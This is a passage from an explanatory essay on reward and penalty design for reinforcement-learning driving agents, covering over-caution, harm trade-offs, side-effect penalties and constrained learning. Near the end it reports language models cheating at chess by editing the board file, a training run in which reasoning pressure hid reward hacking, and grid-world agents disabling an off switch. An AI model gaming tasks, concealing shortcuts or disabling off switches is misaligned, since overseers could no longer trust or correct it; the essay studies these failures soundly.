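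The reward in *CaRL* avoids the problem because it gives points only for progress along the route, up to a total of 100, so a waiting vehicle gains nothing. Jaeger and colleagues also kept the extra penalty for a collision at 1 point so that, early in training, an agent would not score lower by driving than by staying parked. By their formula, an agent that crashes after 2% of the route still scores 1 point more than a parked car, if it has broken no other rules.

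Other designers add a reward for movement or a cost for waiting. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a collision penalty taught the agent to avoid collisions but left it too conservative, and adds a reward for high speed. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot to get out of narrow dead ends, with 500 points for escaping, −100 for a minor collision and −500 for a crash. To discourage freezing, each step also earns

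|v| + |ω| + v × cos θ

where v is the speed, ω is the rate of turn and θ is the angle between the robot's heading and the exit. The first two terms reward any movement, even in the wrong direction. A robot that shuttled back and forth at a speed of 0.5 would earn about 0.5 per step, because the third term roughly cancels out. After 1,000 steps it would have earned as much as by escaping, which is the same kind of loophole as in the boat race. Short runs would limit the damage.

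*Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount from the reward at every step in a parking task, so that the car does not stand idle or spin in place. The car earns nothing just for moving. As with other negative step rewards, though, too large a penalty could make crashing early score better than continuing to drive.

### Timid and aggressive versions of GT Sophy

GT Sophy is an agent that Sony AI built to race against people in Gran Turismo Sport. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how hard it was to set the penalties for touching other cars. Racing allows some accidental contact, and human stewards decide case by case who deserves a penalty. The agent received a signal from the game when contact occurred, but no information about who was at fault.

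The team first tried to penalise the agent according to blame. As their formulas for blame became more precise, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. For the final races, the team therefore penalised the agent for every collision it was involved in, regardless of fault, and added penalties for contact that stewards would probably consider unacceptable. One of these, for running into the car ahead, grew with the square of the difference in velocity.

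Raising the penalty for any collision caused the opposite problem at the Circuit de la Sarthe, where the cars exceed 300 km/h and collisions are hard to avoid. It made the agent "very timid", so the researchers instead added a second fixed penalty for collisions they called unsporting. This applied when the agent hit an opponent from behind or from the side on a straight, or was in any collision on a bend unless an opponent ran into the back of it. The agent could avoid this penalty by driving more carefully around others, whereas the higher general penalty also applied to contact it could avoid only by staying away from other cars.

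The agent also tended not to overtake when its task reward depended only on progress around the track. It learned to follow a fast enough opponent, which earned a large reward without risking a collision. Wurman and colleagues added a reward for gaining ground on any opponent up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, and an equal penalty for losing ground, so that the agent could not gain extra reward by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking the same car.

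When the researchers removed parts of the collision penalties, the agent scored differently in team races and caused more questionable collisions, and test drivers and stewards found all these versions much too unsportsmanlike. An agent that trained only against the game's slow built-in drivers became too aggressive, while one that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. The same penalty weights can therefore produce a bold or a timid driver, depending on the opponents it trains against.

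A team of four human champions beat four copies of GT Sophy by 86 points to 70 in July 2021 and lost the rematch in October by 104 to 52. Between the two events, the researchers changed the rewards only slightly but also enlarged the network and improved the training and the opponents, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the penalties.

Later racing agents have kept the combination of fixed and speed-dependent penalties. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) lists the reward weights for an agent that drives Gran Turismo 7 from camera images. The penalty for contact with another car is 6 points plus half the square of the difference in speed. If the units are metres and seconds, the agent loses 18.5 points for a bump at a difference of 5 m/s. It gets 3 points for each metre gained on a nearby opponent,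 so a gain of about six metres offsets the bump. That trade-off may suit a race but would be reckless on a public road. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) adjusts the collision and overtaking weights in the same game to make an agent more aggressive or more timid.

### Whether realistic penalties leave a learner stuck

These cases support an objection to the indifference-point test, under which designers penalise crashes heavily enough that driving is worthwhile only at an acceptable crash rate. Knox and colleagues themselves note that, with such a penalty, an algorithm may correctly learn that its current policy is too dangerous to drive and get stuck in the local optimum of not moving. A designer might conclude that the collision penalty has to be lighter so that the agent will practise.

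Knox and colleagues answer that leniency does not solve the problem for long. The weight needed to discourage crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the agent currently drives. In the example with 10 points per trip, the weight has to stay below 7.5 for a beginner who crashes on 80% of trips, but it can rise to 45 at a crash rate of 20% and 495 at 2%. A weight that suits the beginner is far too small for the skilled driver. Knox and colleagues argue that the true reward should not depend on the agent's skill, because it is part of the definition of the task.

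They suggest two ways to keep a realistic penalty. One is to begin with a policy that already drives competently. *CorrectionPlanner* does something like this by imitating recorded drivers first, and its reward for progress then discourages very slow driving. The other is to write the true reward with the risk tolerance the designer wants on real roads, then start training with a small collision weight and raise it gradually to its true value. The small weight is a temporary form of shaping, so once it reaches its true value, the best policy is the one the true reward defines.

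Song and colleagues used both ideas in Gran Turismo Sport. Their agent first learned to drive fast on an empty track, then learned to overtake with collision weights of 0.005 for walls and for other cars. In the third stage, the researchers doubled both weights to 0.01 and continued training. They had expected that an agent trained to overtake from the start would settle on a poor policy, because it would rarely overtake anyone before it could drive. In their comparison, the agent that learned to race first learned faster and ended up performing better.

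This is good evidence for starting with a competent policy, but weaker evidence for raising the penalty gradually. The learning curves compare training with and without the racing stage. They do not compare a gradual increase in the penalty with a full penalty from the start. The final weight of 0.01 also does not correspond to any chosen level of risk. In the run the researchers examined closely, the agent with the doubled weights overtook five cars faster than an expert human player but hit the walls and other cars more often.

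Increasing the weight gradually also doesn't help an agent that cannot learn to drive safely enough for the true weight. If the true weight in the example were 9,995, driving would be worthwhile only if the agent crashed on fewer than one in 1,000 trips. An agent whose crash rate never fell below 2% would stop driving once the weight passed 495. The method gives the agent time to improve before the full penalty applies, but it crashes often during that time, so the method is acceptable in a simulator and not on a road.

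The reward in *CaRL* has some of the same effect without a schedule, because a crash loses the agent more reward as it learns to get further. But this loss can't exceed the 100 points for the route, so the effective penalty stops growing long before it reaches a realistic level.

### Over-caution in recent driving tests

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tested an alternative to a fixed schedule. They trained agents in simulated traffic on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the same policy controlled most of the vehicles. Each vehicle had random penalty weights, which were among the policy's inputs. One network therefore learned to drive both carelessly and carefully, and the researchers could choose the weights after training. For their tests in CARLA, they set every weight to the highest value used in training.

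At that setting, a collision at 10 m/s subtracts 2 points, as much as the agent gains from eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. The incentive to start moving again after a stop is weak by comparison. A car standing straight in the centre of its lane gets about 0.00027 points per step, and moving adds only 0.00025, so nearly all of the incentive comes from the 0.25 points for reaching the next waypoint.

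The car became blocked in 17% of the CARLA scenarios, in two kinds of situation. Sometimes it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming one. Both braked in time to avoid a collision, but then neither did anything to resolve the stand-off. In other cases the car stopped in the middle of a tight bend, even when it had room to complete the turn.

High penalties are a plausible cause of the stand-offs, but the test did not compare lower weights, so it does not establish this. The researchers suspect that the agent stopped in bends because it had never trained on CARLA's maps. They also trained two networks with the same rewards, and one became blocked two to four times as often as the other on the three sets of routes, a difference that heavy penalties cannot explain. The agents were not cautious in every respect, as they often ran red lights and left the road.

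Needless stopping can also endanger other people, for example if a driver behind runs into the stationary car. In the tests by Sisask and colleagues, the better of the two networks collided with other vehicles 15 times, and in three of these collisions the other vehicle hit it from behind. They do not report whether it had braked without good reason, so these three cases are only weak evidence of this danger.

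Common measures of safety can miss this danger. NAVSIM's score, for example, penalises only collisions for which the car is at fault, so a car that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind may lose no points for the collision. GT Sophy's penalty applies to any contact, regardless of fault, so it at least discourages moves that the driver behind wouldn't expect. A test for over-caution would also have to count near misses and hard braking among the following vehicles, in a simulator where those vehicles react as human drivers do.

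## Penalties that replace one harm with another

An agent that keeps driving will sometimes be unable to avoid every penalty, or will not yet have learned how. It then gets the highest return by causing the harm with the smallest weighted penalty, and a harm that no term measures has no penalty at all. A safety term can therefore reduce the harm it measures and make another one more common.

### How the weights set an exchange rate

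Suppose a car is approaching a stopped vehicle too fast. If it brakes in its lane, it will hit the vehicle with probability p. If it swerves, it will certainly leave the road and avoid the collision. With a penalty of w_c for a collision and w_o for leaving the road, and all other rewards equal, swerving has the higher expected reward when

w_o < p × w_c

With w_c = 10 and w_o = 2, the agent does better to swerve whenever the risk of a collision is above 20%. With both penalties at 10, it never gains by swerving. Multiplying both penalties by 100 does not change these results. A designer can therefore raise all the safety weights until driving is worthwhile only at a low crash rate, and still have a bad ratio between the penalties for two harms.

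Swerving off the road is sometimes the right choice, for example if there is a cyclist ahead and the verge is empty. But the low penalty for leaving the road also applies in emergencies that the agent could have prevented. If approaching junctions fast earns 3 extra points and leaving the road loses 2, the agent gains a point each time it drives too fast and then swerves off the road. The penalty is also usually the same whether the car ends up on grass or on a pavement full of people.

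### Leaving the road to avoid a collision

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) trained a model-free agent in SMARTS, a driving simulator, to overtake on a two-lane highway and to turn left at a crossroads and a T-junction without traffic lights. When they penalised collisions more heavily than lesser offences, as many designers do, the car would drive off the road to get the lower penalty instead of learning to avoid collisions.

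So they observed the behaviour rather than just arguing that it might happen, but the evidence is thin. They report it in an appendix, without giving the penalties they tried or how often the car left the road. Even for the published driving results, they trained each agent only once.

The researchers say the problem was worst when the car needed a series of actions to avoid a collision. In the simulator's default settings, a car can stop from its highest speed in a tenth of a second. The researchers limited braking to 6.5 m/s² and let the agent change its action only four times a second. Stopping from 15 m/s then takes 2.3 seconds, or about nine braking decisions in a row. Steering off the road can take fewer decisions, so an agent that is still experimenting will probably discover that first.

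They solved this by assigning the same cost of 10 to a collision, leaving the road, driving on the wrong side and leaving the planned route. The first three also end the run, so the agent loses the rest of its task reward, which is 1 point per metre and 30 for reaching the goal. The learning algorithm keeps these costs separate from the reward and adjusts their common weight during training. Adjusting the weight could not have corrected unequal costs, because the weight scales them all by the same factor.

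The table shows how often two of the five tested methods failed in 2,000 runs, both with equal costs. COX-Q is the paper's own method, and CPPOPID is the established method that had the most collisions.

| Situation | CPPOPID: collisions | CPPOPID: left the road | COX-Q: collisions | COX-Q: left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 331 | 96 | 99 | 4 |
| Crossroads | 183 | 22 | 12 | 2 |
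| T-junction | 195 | 91 | 21 | 0 |

COX-Q rarely left the road but crashed in about 5% of its overtaking runs. CPPOPID left the road 91 times at the T-junction, so equal costs alone are not enough to keep a car on the road. Without published results for unequal costs, it is impossible to tell how much the equal costs helped.

In junction tests by Abouelazm and colleagues, a penalty on risky situations reduced collisions, but more runs ended off the road. The penalty may have replaced one harm with another, though their figures do not show whether the cars left the road to avoid it.

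Equal penalties have a drawback, because they give a car that can no longer stop no incentive to mount the kerb rather than hit a pedestrian. In theory, unequal penalties can also work if even the lowest one exceeds anything the agent can gain by incurring it. In the fast-approach example, the penalty for leaving the road would have to be above 3, and the collision penalty could be much higher. But while the agent is learning, it may still favour the failure with the lower penalty, which seems to be what Li and colleagues saw.

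### When a crash costs less than staying off the road

How long a penalty applies can matter as much as its weight. Li and colleagues also tried letting runs continue after an unsafe event. Cars that had left the road often stayed off it until the run ended, and the agent's stored experience filled with these useless stretches, which severely hindered learning.

A penalty charged at every step can also reverse the intended order of two harms. Hu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model-free agent in a simulator called GPUDrive, using traffic scenes altered to make them more dangerous for that particular agent. They publish these parts of the reward:

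r = −3.5 × collision − 0.75 × off road + 0.5 × goal reached

The collision penalty applies only once, because the simulator removes a crashed car, while the off-road penalty applies at every step until the car returns to the road. Hu and colleagues explain that the larger collision penalty encourages the agent to put avoiding collisions first.

The next table is calculated from these weights, without discounting, and does not describe the agent's actual behavior. For comparison, a crash scores −3.5.

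| Steps off the road | Off-road penalty | Total if the car then reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −3.00 | −2.50 |
| 5 | −3.75 | −3.25 |
| 6 | −4.50 | −4.00 |
| 20 | −15.00 | −14.50 |

Five steps off the road carry a larger penalty than a crash, even with the published discount factor of 0.99, which lowers their total from 3.75 to 3.68. If the car goes on to reach the goal, the extra 0.5 points make five steps slightly better than a crash, but six are worse. At ten steps a second, six steps last 0.6 seconds, which is very little time to steer back. By these terms alone, a car that would otherwise spend two seconds off the road would lose about 11 fewer points by hitting a post immediately.

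The full reward may not have this fault, because a car that crashes early also loses whatever it would have earned from GPUDrive's other shaping terms. Hu and colleagues kept those terms but do not list them.

The test results show no sign that the agent crashed on purpose. On the original scenes of a difficult NAVSIM test, it scored 99.8% for avoiding at-fault collisions and 97.8% for staying on the drivable area. On harder, synthetic scenes, it scored 96.7% and 93.7%. These scores do not measure what the car did after leaving the road. Comparing them with the results of ordinary training does not help, because the article gives the ordinary agent the same six scores as an unrelated system called NavFormer, which suggests an error in one of its tables.

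A designer can prevent the reversal by ending the run when the car leaves the road and applying a single penalty. Alternatively, the designer can make the collision penalty larger than the largest possible total penalty for being off the road. For a run of 100 steps, the collision penalty would have to exceed 75 points, which could lead an agent early in training to avoid driving.

### The car that kept to the middle of the track

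Some safety terms measure a way of driving that usually goes with safety. For example, a car that stays in the middle of the road seldom runs off it, and its distance from the middle is easy to calculate. In *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018) trained a model-free agent to drive in a realistic rally game using only images from a forward-facing camera. The team compared four rewards, which Knox and colleagues list. In the formulas, v is the car's speed along the road, α is the angle between the car's heading and the road, d is the car's distance from the middle, and w is the road's width.

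| Reward | How the car's position affects it |
|---|---|
| v | No effect |
| v × (cos α − d) | Penalty grows steadily with distance from the middle |
| v × (cos α − max(d − 0.5w, 0)) | No penalty until the edge of the road |
| v × (cos α − 1/(1 + exp(−4(d − 0.5w)))) | Almost no penalty until close to the edge |

The fastest line through a bend usually starts near the outer edge, passes close to the inner edge and runs wide again, because a gentler curve allows a higher speed. The steady distance penalty reduces the reward for taking this line. If d is in metres, a car pointing straight along the road receives a reward equal to its speed v in the middle, zero at one metre to the side and −2v at three metres, where driving faster lowers the reward further. The car therefore kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line.

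In a race this only makes the car slower, but on a public road a similar term could make driving more dangerous. The car would lose reward for moving a metre to the side to give a cyclist more room, but not for passing too close, unless another term penalised that.

The last two formulas avoid most of this problem by penalising the car for leaving the road, which is closer to the actual harm. On a road 8 metres wide, the penalty in the last formula is 0.02 times the car's speed when the car is one metre inside the edge and 0.98 times its speed when it is one metre outside. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing*, a 2024 survey, describes two further rewards for racing cars, one for progress along the track and one for choosing the same actions as a planner that follows an optimised racing line.

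Time to collision is a more direct measure of danger, but it is still a proxy. Li and colleagues tried it as a cost, along with a measure of risk in the area around the car. The agent learned faster at first but ended up performing worse than with costs for actual failures. They suggest that such measures cover only certain kinds of collision and may discourage the agent from exploring other solutions. They give no figures for this, and Abouelazm and colleagues got fewer collisions with a similar term, so the value of such a term probably depends on the task and the rest of the reward.

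### Penalties for side effects

Nobody can list every harm in advance, so some researchers have tried a general penalty for changing the surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

r − β × d(s, s′)

where r is the task reward, β is the penalty weight, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and d measures how far the two differ. If β is well chosen, the agent will walk round a vase instead of breaking it to save time, but will still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette. The choice of baseline, however, can give the agent a reason to do harm that it would otherwise have had no reason to do.

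| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | Unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent started | Blocks changes made by others |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoes its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | Neither, in these tests |

The researchers tested the starting-state baseline in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can never restore the starting state. With two of the three measures of difference they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it. These agents scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is interfering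 with the meal, while an agent with no side-effect penalty scored 0.8.

In another grid world, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase counts as a side effect, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. Several versions of the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

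Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty for the intact vase is 1.5 points per step and 18 steps remain. The agent loses 27 points if it leaves the vase safe but 3 if it puts the vase back after two steps. A larger β would strengthen the incentive to put it back. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and used the best one for each version of the penalty, so a poorly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the failures.

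The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent only once for moving the vase, in the same step as it earns the reward, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. A vase that the agent puts on the belt is still intact at the next step and breaks only later. To account for such delayed harm, the method predicts two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one starting from the current state and one from the baseline, and compares them.

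These predictions require a dynamics model. The agent in the experiments learned without one, but the researchers used a perfect simulator to calculate what would happen if the agent did nothing. A real vehicle would have to use a learned model, and an error in either predicted future could make a side effect appear where there is none or hide a real one.

The measure of difference can also fail if it records only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, because breaking one vase then incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead use relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. Suppose there are 100 states and the agent could reach all of them by the baseline. Pushing a box into a corner might put 60 of them permanently out of reach, for a penalty of 0.6, while pushing it to the side might rule out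 only 10, for a penalty of 0.1. In their test with a box, this measure led the agent to take the less damaging route. The simpler measure gave both routes the maximum penalty, and the agent pushed the box into the corner.

In a further test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end its run before it reached the goal. With the inaction baseline, most agents penalised only for losing options disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change in their options did not. But penalising every change can also stop an agent from making useful ones.

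Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a car. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, a car that stops steering will crash. Spilling coffee in the car would then carry no penalty, because the baseline crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they note that a baseline that works for every task is hard to define. Their exact method also compares every pair of states, which is feasible in a small grid world but not in traffic.

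### Whether stronger optimisers exploit these gaps more

A weak agent may never find a harmful behavior that its reward penalizes too lightly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents find more of these behaviors. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained model-free agents on them, and scored the results with the intended reward, which they call the true reward. They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks.

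In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored worse on the true reward, and in four of those five the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size. Four of the nine rewards concerned traffic and were meant to keep both journey times and acceleration low.

| Fault in the traffic reward | Did larger networks do worse on the true reward? |
|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes, suddenly |
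| Average speed used instead of journey time | Yes, suddenly |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |

When the reward was average speed, smaller networks let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road. In an invented example, 20 cars are on the highway at 25 m/s, and letting one car merge at 20 m/s slows them to 23 m/s. The average speed is 22.9 m/s if the car merges and 23.8 m/s if it never moves. Stopping the car earns a higher reward because the small gains in speed for the other 20 cars outweigh the loss for the stopped car, even though its passengers never arrive.

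Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In traffic, agents that could control acceleration more finely scored about the same on the faulty reward but lower on the true reward. In an Atari game where the reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* explains why this can happen even when the reward is mostly right. This 2026 analysis concerns systems that learn from human preferences and writes their reward as

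r = α × q + (1 − α) × s

where q is how acceptable a result really is, s is an irrelevant feature that the reward also favours, and α is the weight on q. Suppose α is 0.7. A careful drive with q = 0.9 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0.63, and a risky drive with q = 0.5 and s = 1 gets 0.65. An agent too weak to tell them apart chooses each half the time, for an average q of 0.7. A perfect optimiser always chooses the risky drive, and its average q is 0.5.

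For the same reason, designers cannot rely on a reward that usually agrees with their aim. Pan and colleagues found that the faulty and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including some where larger agents did worse. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each detector they report did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

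Greater capability does not always make things worse. In a version of the same Atari game that rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, agents with larger networks flew better and also scored more points, which was the true aim. Some agents, though, exploited a bug that kept the plane from moving at the start of the level. The researchers used network size as a rough measure of capability and designed the tasks to have faulty rewards, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

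Tests of language models give more recent but less direct evidence. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 36% of its runs, while the later o3 cheated in 88%, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The two models differ in more than capability, and the task had no safety penalty, so the experiment does not isolate the effect that Pan and colleagues studied.

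Training can also hide a behaviour instead of reducing it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with reward hacking (earning reward through unintended shortcuts) became 61% less frequent. But signs of such shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible to the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less often.

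None of these experiments tested a vehicle that plans with a learned dynamics model. A more accurate model would help such a vehicle avoid collisions, but it would also predict more reliably when leaving the road would incur a smaller penalty than colliding. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that better learning can reduce collisions without increasing road departures. When all the main failures carried the same penalty, their strongest method had fewer of both than their weakest.

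## Other ways to set the trade-off: constraints, human comparisons and automated search

A badly chosen penalty weight can make a car drive recklessly, stop or leave the road, and designers usually discover this only after training. Several methods avoid setting the weight by hand, but each requires the designer to choose something else instead.

| Method | What replaces the hand-chosen weight | What the designer still chooses |
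|---|---|---|
| Constrained learning | A weight that adjusts during training | The limit on harm, and what counts as harm |
| Action filter or planner with hard constraints | A rule that excludes dangerous actions | The safety margin or permitted risk, and the model that predicts danger |
| Strict priority order | A ranking of the objectives | The order, and which differences are too small to count |
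| Learning from comparisons | Weights fitted to judgements about pairs of drives | The terms in the reward, and which drives to compare |
| Automated search | Reward functions written by a language model | The description of the task, and the test of success |

### A weight that adjusts during training

In constrained learning, the designer sets a limit d on the expected harm per trip. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected task return that stays within the limit. The usual method puts both aims into one formula, called the Lagrangian:

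L = expected task return − λ × (expected harm − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ does the work of the penalty weight w. Training alternates between two steps. First the agent improves its policy with λ held fixed, just as it would with an ordinary penalty. Then the algorithm measures the harm that the policy causes and updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η × (measured harm − d), but never less than 0

The step size η sets how fast the weight λ changes. The weight rises at every update while the policy exceeds the limit, and falls when the policy is safer than the limit requires.

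In an example with invented numbers, an agent can drive at three speeds. Driving fast gives a task return of 10 and a crash on 5% of trips, medium speed gives a return of 9 and a crash on 2%, and driving slowly gives a return of 7 and a crash on 0.5%. The limit is a crash on 1% of trips, η is 1,000, and the agent finds the best policy for each new weight before the next update.

| λ | Score for fast | Score for medium | Score for slow | Policy chosen | Change in λ |
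|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 7 | Fast | +40 |
| 40 | 8 | 8.2 | 6.8 | Medium | +10 |
| 130 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.35 | Medium | +10 |
| 140 | 3 | 6.2 | 6.3 | Slow | −5 |
| 135 | 3.25 | 6.3 | 6.325 | Slow | −5 |

(The scores leave out λ × d, which is the same for all three policies.) The weight climbs from 40 to 130 in steps of 10, because driving at medium speed still exceeds the limit. It then cycles through 130, 140 and 135. In each cycle, the agent drives at medium speed once and slowly twice, so the average crash rate is exactly 1%.

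Massiani and colleagues showed that no fixed penalty could reliably produce that average. But the average is taken over the whole cycle, so any one policy may not match it. If the designer stops training when λ is 130, the finished car crashes at twice the permitted rate. Most real policies change more gradually than this, but the designer still needs to measure the harm that the final policy causes.

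A limit is easier to discuss than a weight, because a regulator can judge whether one crash in 100 trips is acceptable but probably can't judge whether a weight of 133 is. Someone still has to choose the limit, however, and the obvious choice of zero may not work. *SafeDreamer* used a small positive limit for this reason.

The designer still has to weight different harms relative to each other, as Li, Kooij and Spaan did for collisions and road departures. Separate limits for collisions and road departures, each with its own multiplier, would remove the need to weigh one against the other, but the designer would have to set two limits. A limit on average harm also allows a policy to be very safe on most roads and dangerous at one junction.

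The update depends on measuring the harm accurately. If the limit is one crash per 500,000 km, the agent has to drive millions of kilometres before there is enough data to determine whether λ should rise or fall. An agent that trains in imagination can cover that distance without real driving, but if its model fails to predict crashes, the measured harm will be too low and λ will fall when it should rise.

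### The problem of rare accidents

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that any accident penalty large enough to make a learned policy safe enough also makes learning impractically noisy. Suppose a drive that ends in an accident has a total reward of −r, every other drive has a total between −1 and 1, and the probability of an accident is p. Accidents then lower the expected reward by p × r. If this product is much smaller than 1, the agent may gain more from a few extra overtakes than it loses by driving recklessly. So r must be larger than 1/p, preferably much larger.

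The noise comes from the variance of the total reward, which is approximately

variance ≈ p × r²

Even if r is only 1/p, the variance is 1/p. The next table shows the consequences for three accident rates. Its last column is the number of drives needed to estimate a policy's average reward with a standard error of 0.1.

| Accident probability per drive | Penalty r = 1/p | Standard deviation of the reward | Drives needed |
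|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | About 32,000 | 100 billion |

The last row uses the accident rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give as an example. They train with a policy gradient method, which changes the policy after each drive in proportion to the total reward. One accident can therefore outweigh millions of ordinary drives. A batch of drives without an accident contains no direct information about how to avoid one. Noise is usually reduced by subtracting an estimate of the typical reward, but here that estimate would be just as noisy. With any algorithm, the agent needs 1/p drives on average to experience its first accident.

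The argument is convincing for an agent that learns about accidents only by having them at their natural rate, but it applies less to some of the methods already described. A designer can train on scenes in which crashes are common, or penalise short times to collision, which occur far more often than crashes. An agent with a dynamics model can multiply a predicted crash probability by the penalty without waiting for a crash. The difficulty then lies in the model, which would have to distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a million. Constrained learning has the same problem, because it has to measure the accident rate to set λ.

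### Keeping safety outside the learned part

As a remedy, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose splitting the driving policy into two parts. The learned part chooses what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for every other vehicle (give way to it, go first or keep clear of it). The second part, which does not learn, turns these into a path.

This planner gives each path a penalty for every Desire it fails to meet. A car that should give way, for instance, ought to reach the point where the two paths cross at least 0.5 seconds after the other vehicle. A path that gets there 0.2 seconds after the other vehicle has a penalty of 0.3, and one that gets there 0.6 seconds after has no penalty. The planner chooses the path with the lowest weighted sum of penalties from those that satisfy the hard constraints. These constraints exclude any path that leaves the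 road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same time.

The learned part can then deal mainly with comfort and negotiating with other drivers, and its reward does not need an enormous accident penalty. The designer still chooses the weights inside the planner and the distance that counts as close. The constraints also depend on accurate predictions of where other vehicles will go.

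In the published example, a path consists of ten points a tenth of a second apart, so the planner checks one second ahead. At the assumed speed of 16 m/s, the car covers 16 metres in that second. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs 21 metres to stop, so the planned path could first violate the constraint when the car is already too close to a stationary obstacle to stop. Like a penalty, a hard constraint needs a long enough planning horizon.

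Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a double merge, where vehicles join from both sides and some must cross to the other side. They used proprietary software, reported no accident rates, and described the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. The demonstration therefore supports the idea that the split can work but does not measure how safe it is.

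A simpler arrangement lets the learned policy choose the action after a filter has removed the dangerous options. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) uses such a filter for turns at junctions without signs. The car can wait or set off at one of three accelerations. For each acceleration, a program predicts the positions of all vehicles until the turn is complete, assuming that the other vehicles keep a constant speed. It surrounds each position with a margin that grows with time and blocks the action if two margins overlap. The overrides in the 100-car highway test were also separate from the learned policy, but they replaced its action with a fixed one instead of limiting its options.

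The agent learned without its own dynamics model and had no collisions in its 20,000 simulated training trials. The filter's guarantee assumes that other drivers behave much as they did in the data and do not try to cause a crash. Isele and colleagues acknowledge that the margins block some safe actions, so the final policy may not be the best available. They ran a trained policy on a real car at a T-junction in Mountain View, California, but report no figures for those drives.

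Even with collisions excluded, the reward still had to balance caution against delay. In one version, the agent received

0.1 × (d − 10) for completing the turn, where d is the smallest distance to another vehicle in metres

z for running out of time

The researchers tried values of −1, −5 and −10 for z. Suppose the agent could turn now with a gap of 20 metres, for a reward of 1, or wait for a possible gap of 50 metres, worth 4. By this formula, waiting has the higher expected reward when the chance of the larger gap is above 40% if z = −1, or above 79% if z = −10. The filter removed the need for a collision weight, but the researchers still had to set a weight on waiting by hand.

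### Penalised and filtered policies at the same junction

In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) compared a collision penalty with a filter. A simulated car had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights while avoiding a pedestrian, another car, or both. It could brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate.

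Their filter uses probabilities instead of fixed margins. Before training, a program divides positions and speeds into a grid and calculates, for every state s and action a, the highest achievable probability of finishing the turn without a collision:

P(s, a) = average over the possible next states s′ of [the highest P(s′, a′) for any action a′]

The value is 1 once the car has completed the turn and 0 after a collision. The program repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing. The car may take an action only if the probability of then completing the turn without a collision is above 0.9999. If no action qualifies, it takes the safest one.

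With both a pedestrian and a car, the full grid would have about 23 million states, so the researchers solved the pedestrian and car problems separately. They allowed only actions acceptable in both, with hard braking as the fallback.

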